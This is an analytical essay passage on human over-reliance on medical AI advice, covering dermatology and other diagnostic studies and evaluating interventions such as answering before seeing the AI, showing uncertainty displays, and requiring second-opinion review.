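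The evidence for such a rule is still weak. The researchers chose extreme examples and then described what they had in common, and it is easy to find a theme in a few images. In a proper test, dermatologists would label images as subtle, typical or atypical without knowing how anyone had diagnosed them, and researchers would then compare diagnostic accuracy across the three groups.

The rule also doesn't cover images that mislead both people and the AI, such as the dysplastic nevus. The classifier got it wrong because of its unusual shape, which also looked suspicious to lay people. In the human-first arm, a person who misjudges such an image on her own then sees the AI agree with her. This looks like independent confirmation, although the same misleading feature may have caused both errors.

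### From experiments to clinics

In practice, an AI may be wrong much less often than in these experiments. People would then have more reason to trust it and might check it less, yet fewer mistakes could reach patients. If an AI is wrong in one case in six and users repeat 65% of its errors, they repeat about 11 errors per 100 cases. If it is wrong in only 2 cases per 100 and users repeat 95% of its errors, they repeat about 2. If each person saw two cases in which the AI was wrong, and all users were equally susceptible, the proportion who were deferential (repeating both errors) would rise from about 42% to 90%, while the number of errors repeated per 100 cases would fall by more than four-fifths.

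The comparison is less reassuring if the rare errors are severe or if the AI performs worse on certain patients. Xu and colleagues chose images on which the AI did about equally well for light and dark skin. A hospital's software might be nearly always right overall but much less accurate for one group, and doctors who had learned to trust it on most patients could miss the difference.

A doctor in a clinic can also question and examine the patient. If the AI sees only a photograph, this extra information gives her a good reason to override it, which the PCPs in the experiment didn't have. Her advantage shrinks if the AI also receives the medical record. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians and the AI worked from the same written cases, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians using conventional resources.

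Mistakes in real practice have consequences for patients and doctors, which could make doctors either more or less likely to follow AI advice. A doctor who fears missing a cancer might accept every AI warning and ignore every reassurance, while one who fears blame for overruling the software might follow both. Time pressure could make doctors less likely to check the advice, whereas the dermatology participants could average up to five minutes per image before the researchers excluded them.

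Acceptance may also grow as doctors use a system. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of physicians open to AI help with complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after about an hour. The physicians stated this attitude after a good experience with an accurate AI, and it may not last. Everett and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses to test in real clinics.

Hospitals can count how often doctors override an AI, but judging whether they were right to do so requires a reliable diagnosis, which may exist only for patients who had further tests. If the AI calls a melanoma harmless and the doctor agrees, nobody may order the biopsy that would reveal the error. Records would miss many of the cases in which doctors followed wrong advice. A fair study would need to follow up a random sample of cases, including those in which the doctor and the AI agreed.

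### Interventions against over-reliance

Any intervention that makes people accept less advice will reduce over-reliance. To be useful, it must reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice, or at least prevent enough serious errors to outweigh the mistakes that right advice would have corrected.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The results on order give this only limited support. Lay people were probably less deferential when they answered first, but they were not detectably more accurate. Veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less with both right and wrong advice. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first improved how much people relied on the AI but not their choice of when to rely on it. Committing first may still be worthwhile because it preserves a record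 of the doctor's own judgement and gives her practice at diagnosing alone.

Xu and colleagues also suggest showing lay people similar images instead of text. In the experiment, this reduced the loss on images the AI got wrong by about 4 points, but it also reduced the gain on images the AI got right by 2.5 points. Because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, lay people would have got slightly fewer images right overall. This could still be sensible if the avoided errors were mostly missed melanomas.

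Another proposal is to show how uncertain the AI is about each case. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. The basic form displayed the classifier's confidence, yet lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. People may find a number too easy to ignore, or the classifier may have been confident in its mistakes. A plain warning would help only if it appeared much more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise it would just discourage people from using the advice.

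When a doctor disagrees with the AI, software could show more evidence, including features that count against the AI's diagnosis. Everett and colleagues built a similar system that critiques every diagnosis from both sides. In the second-opinion arm, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement over conventional resources. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the better result, but the physicians and the model version may also have differed. Comparing the two systems in one trial would show whether the design made the difference, especially if the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately.

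A hospital could also require a second human opinion whenever a doctor changes her diagnosis to match the AI's. She would still be free to accept the advice, but the number of reviews needed to find each error would depend heavily on the AI's accuracy. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians switched to the AI's answer 395 times and were wrong after about 16 of those switches, so a second clinician would have had to review about 24 switches for each error. In the Barrett's study by Roser and colleagues, 20 of 106 switches were wrong, or about one in five. The rule would also not cover the 79 decisions in that study in which the endoscopist and the AI made the same error from the start.
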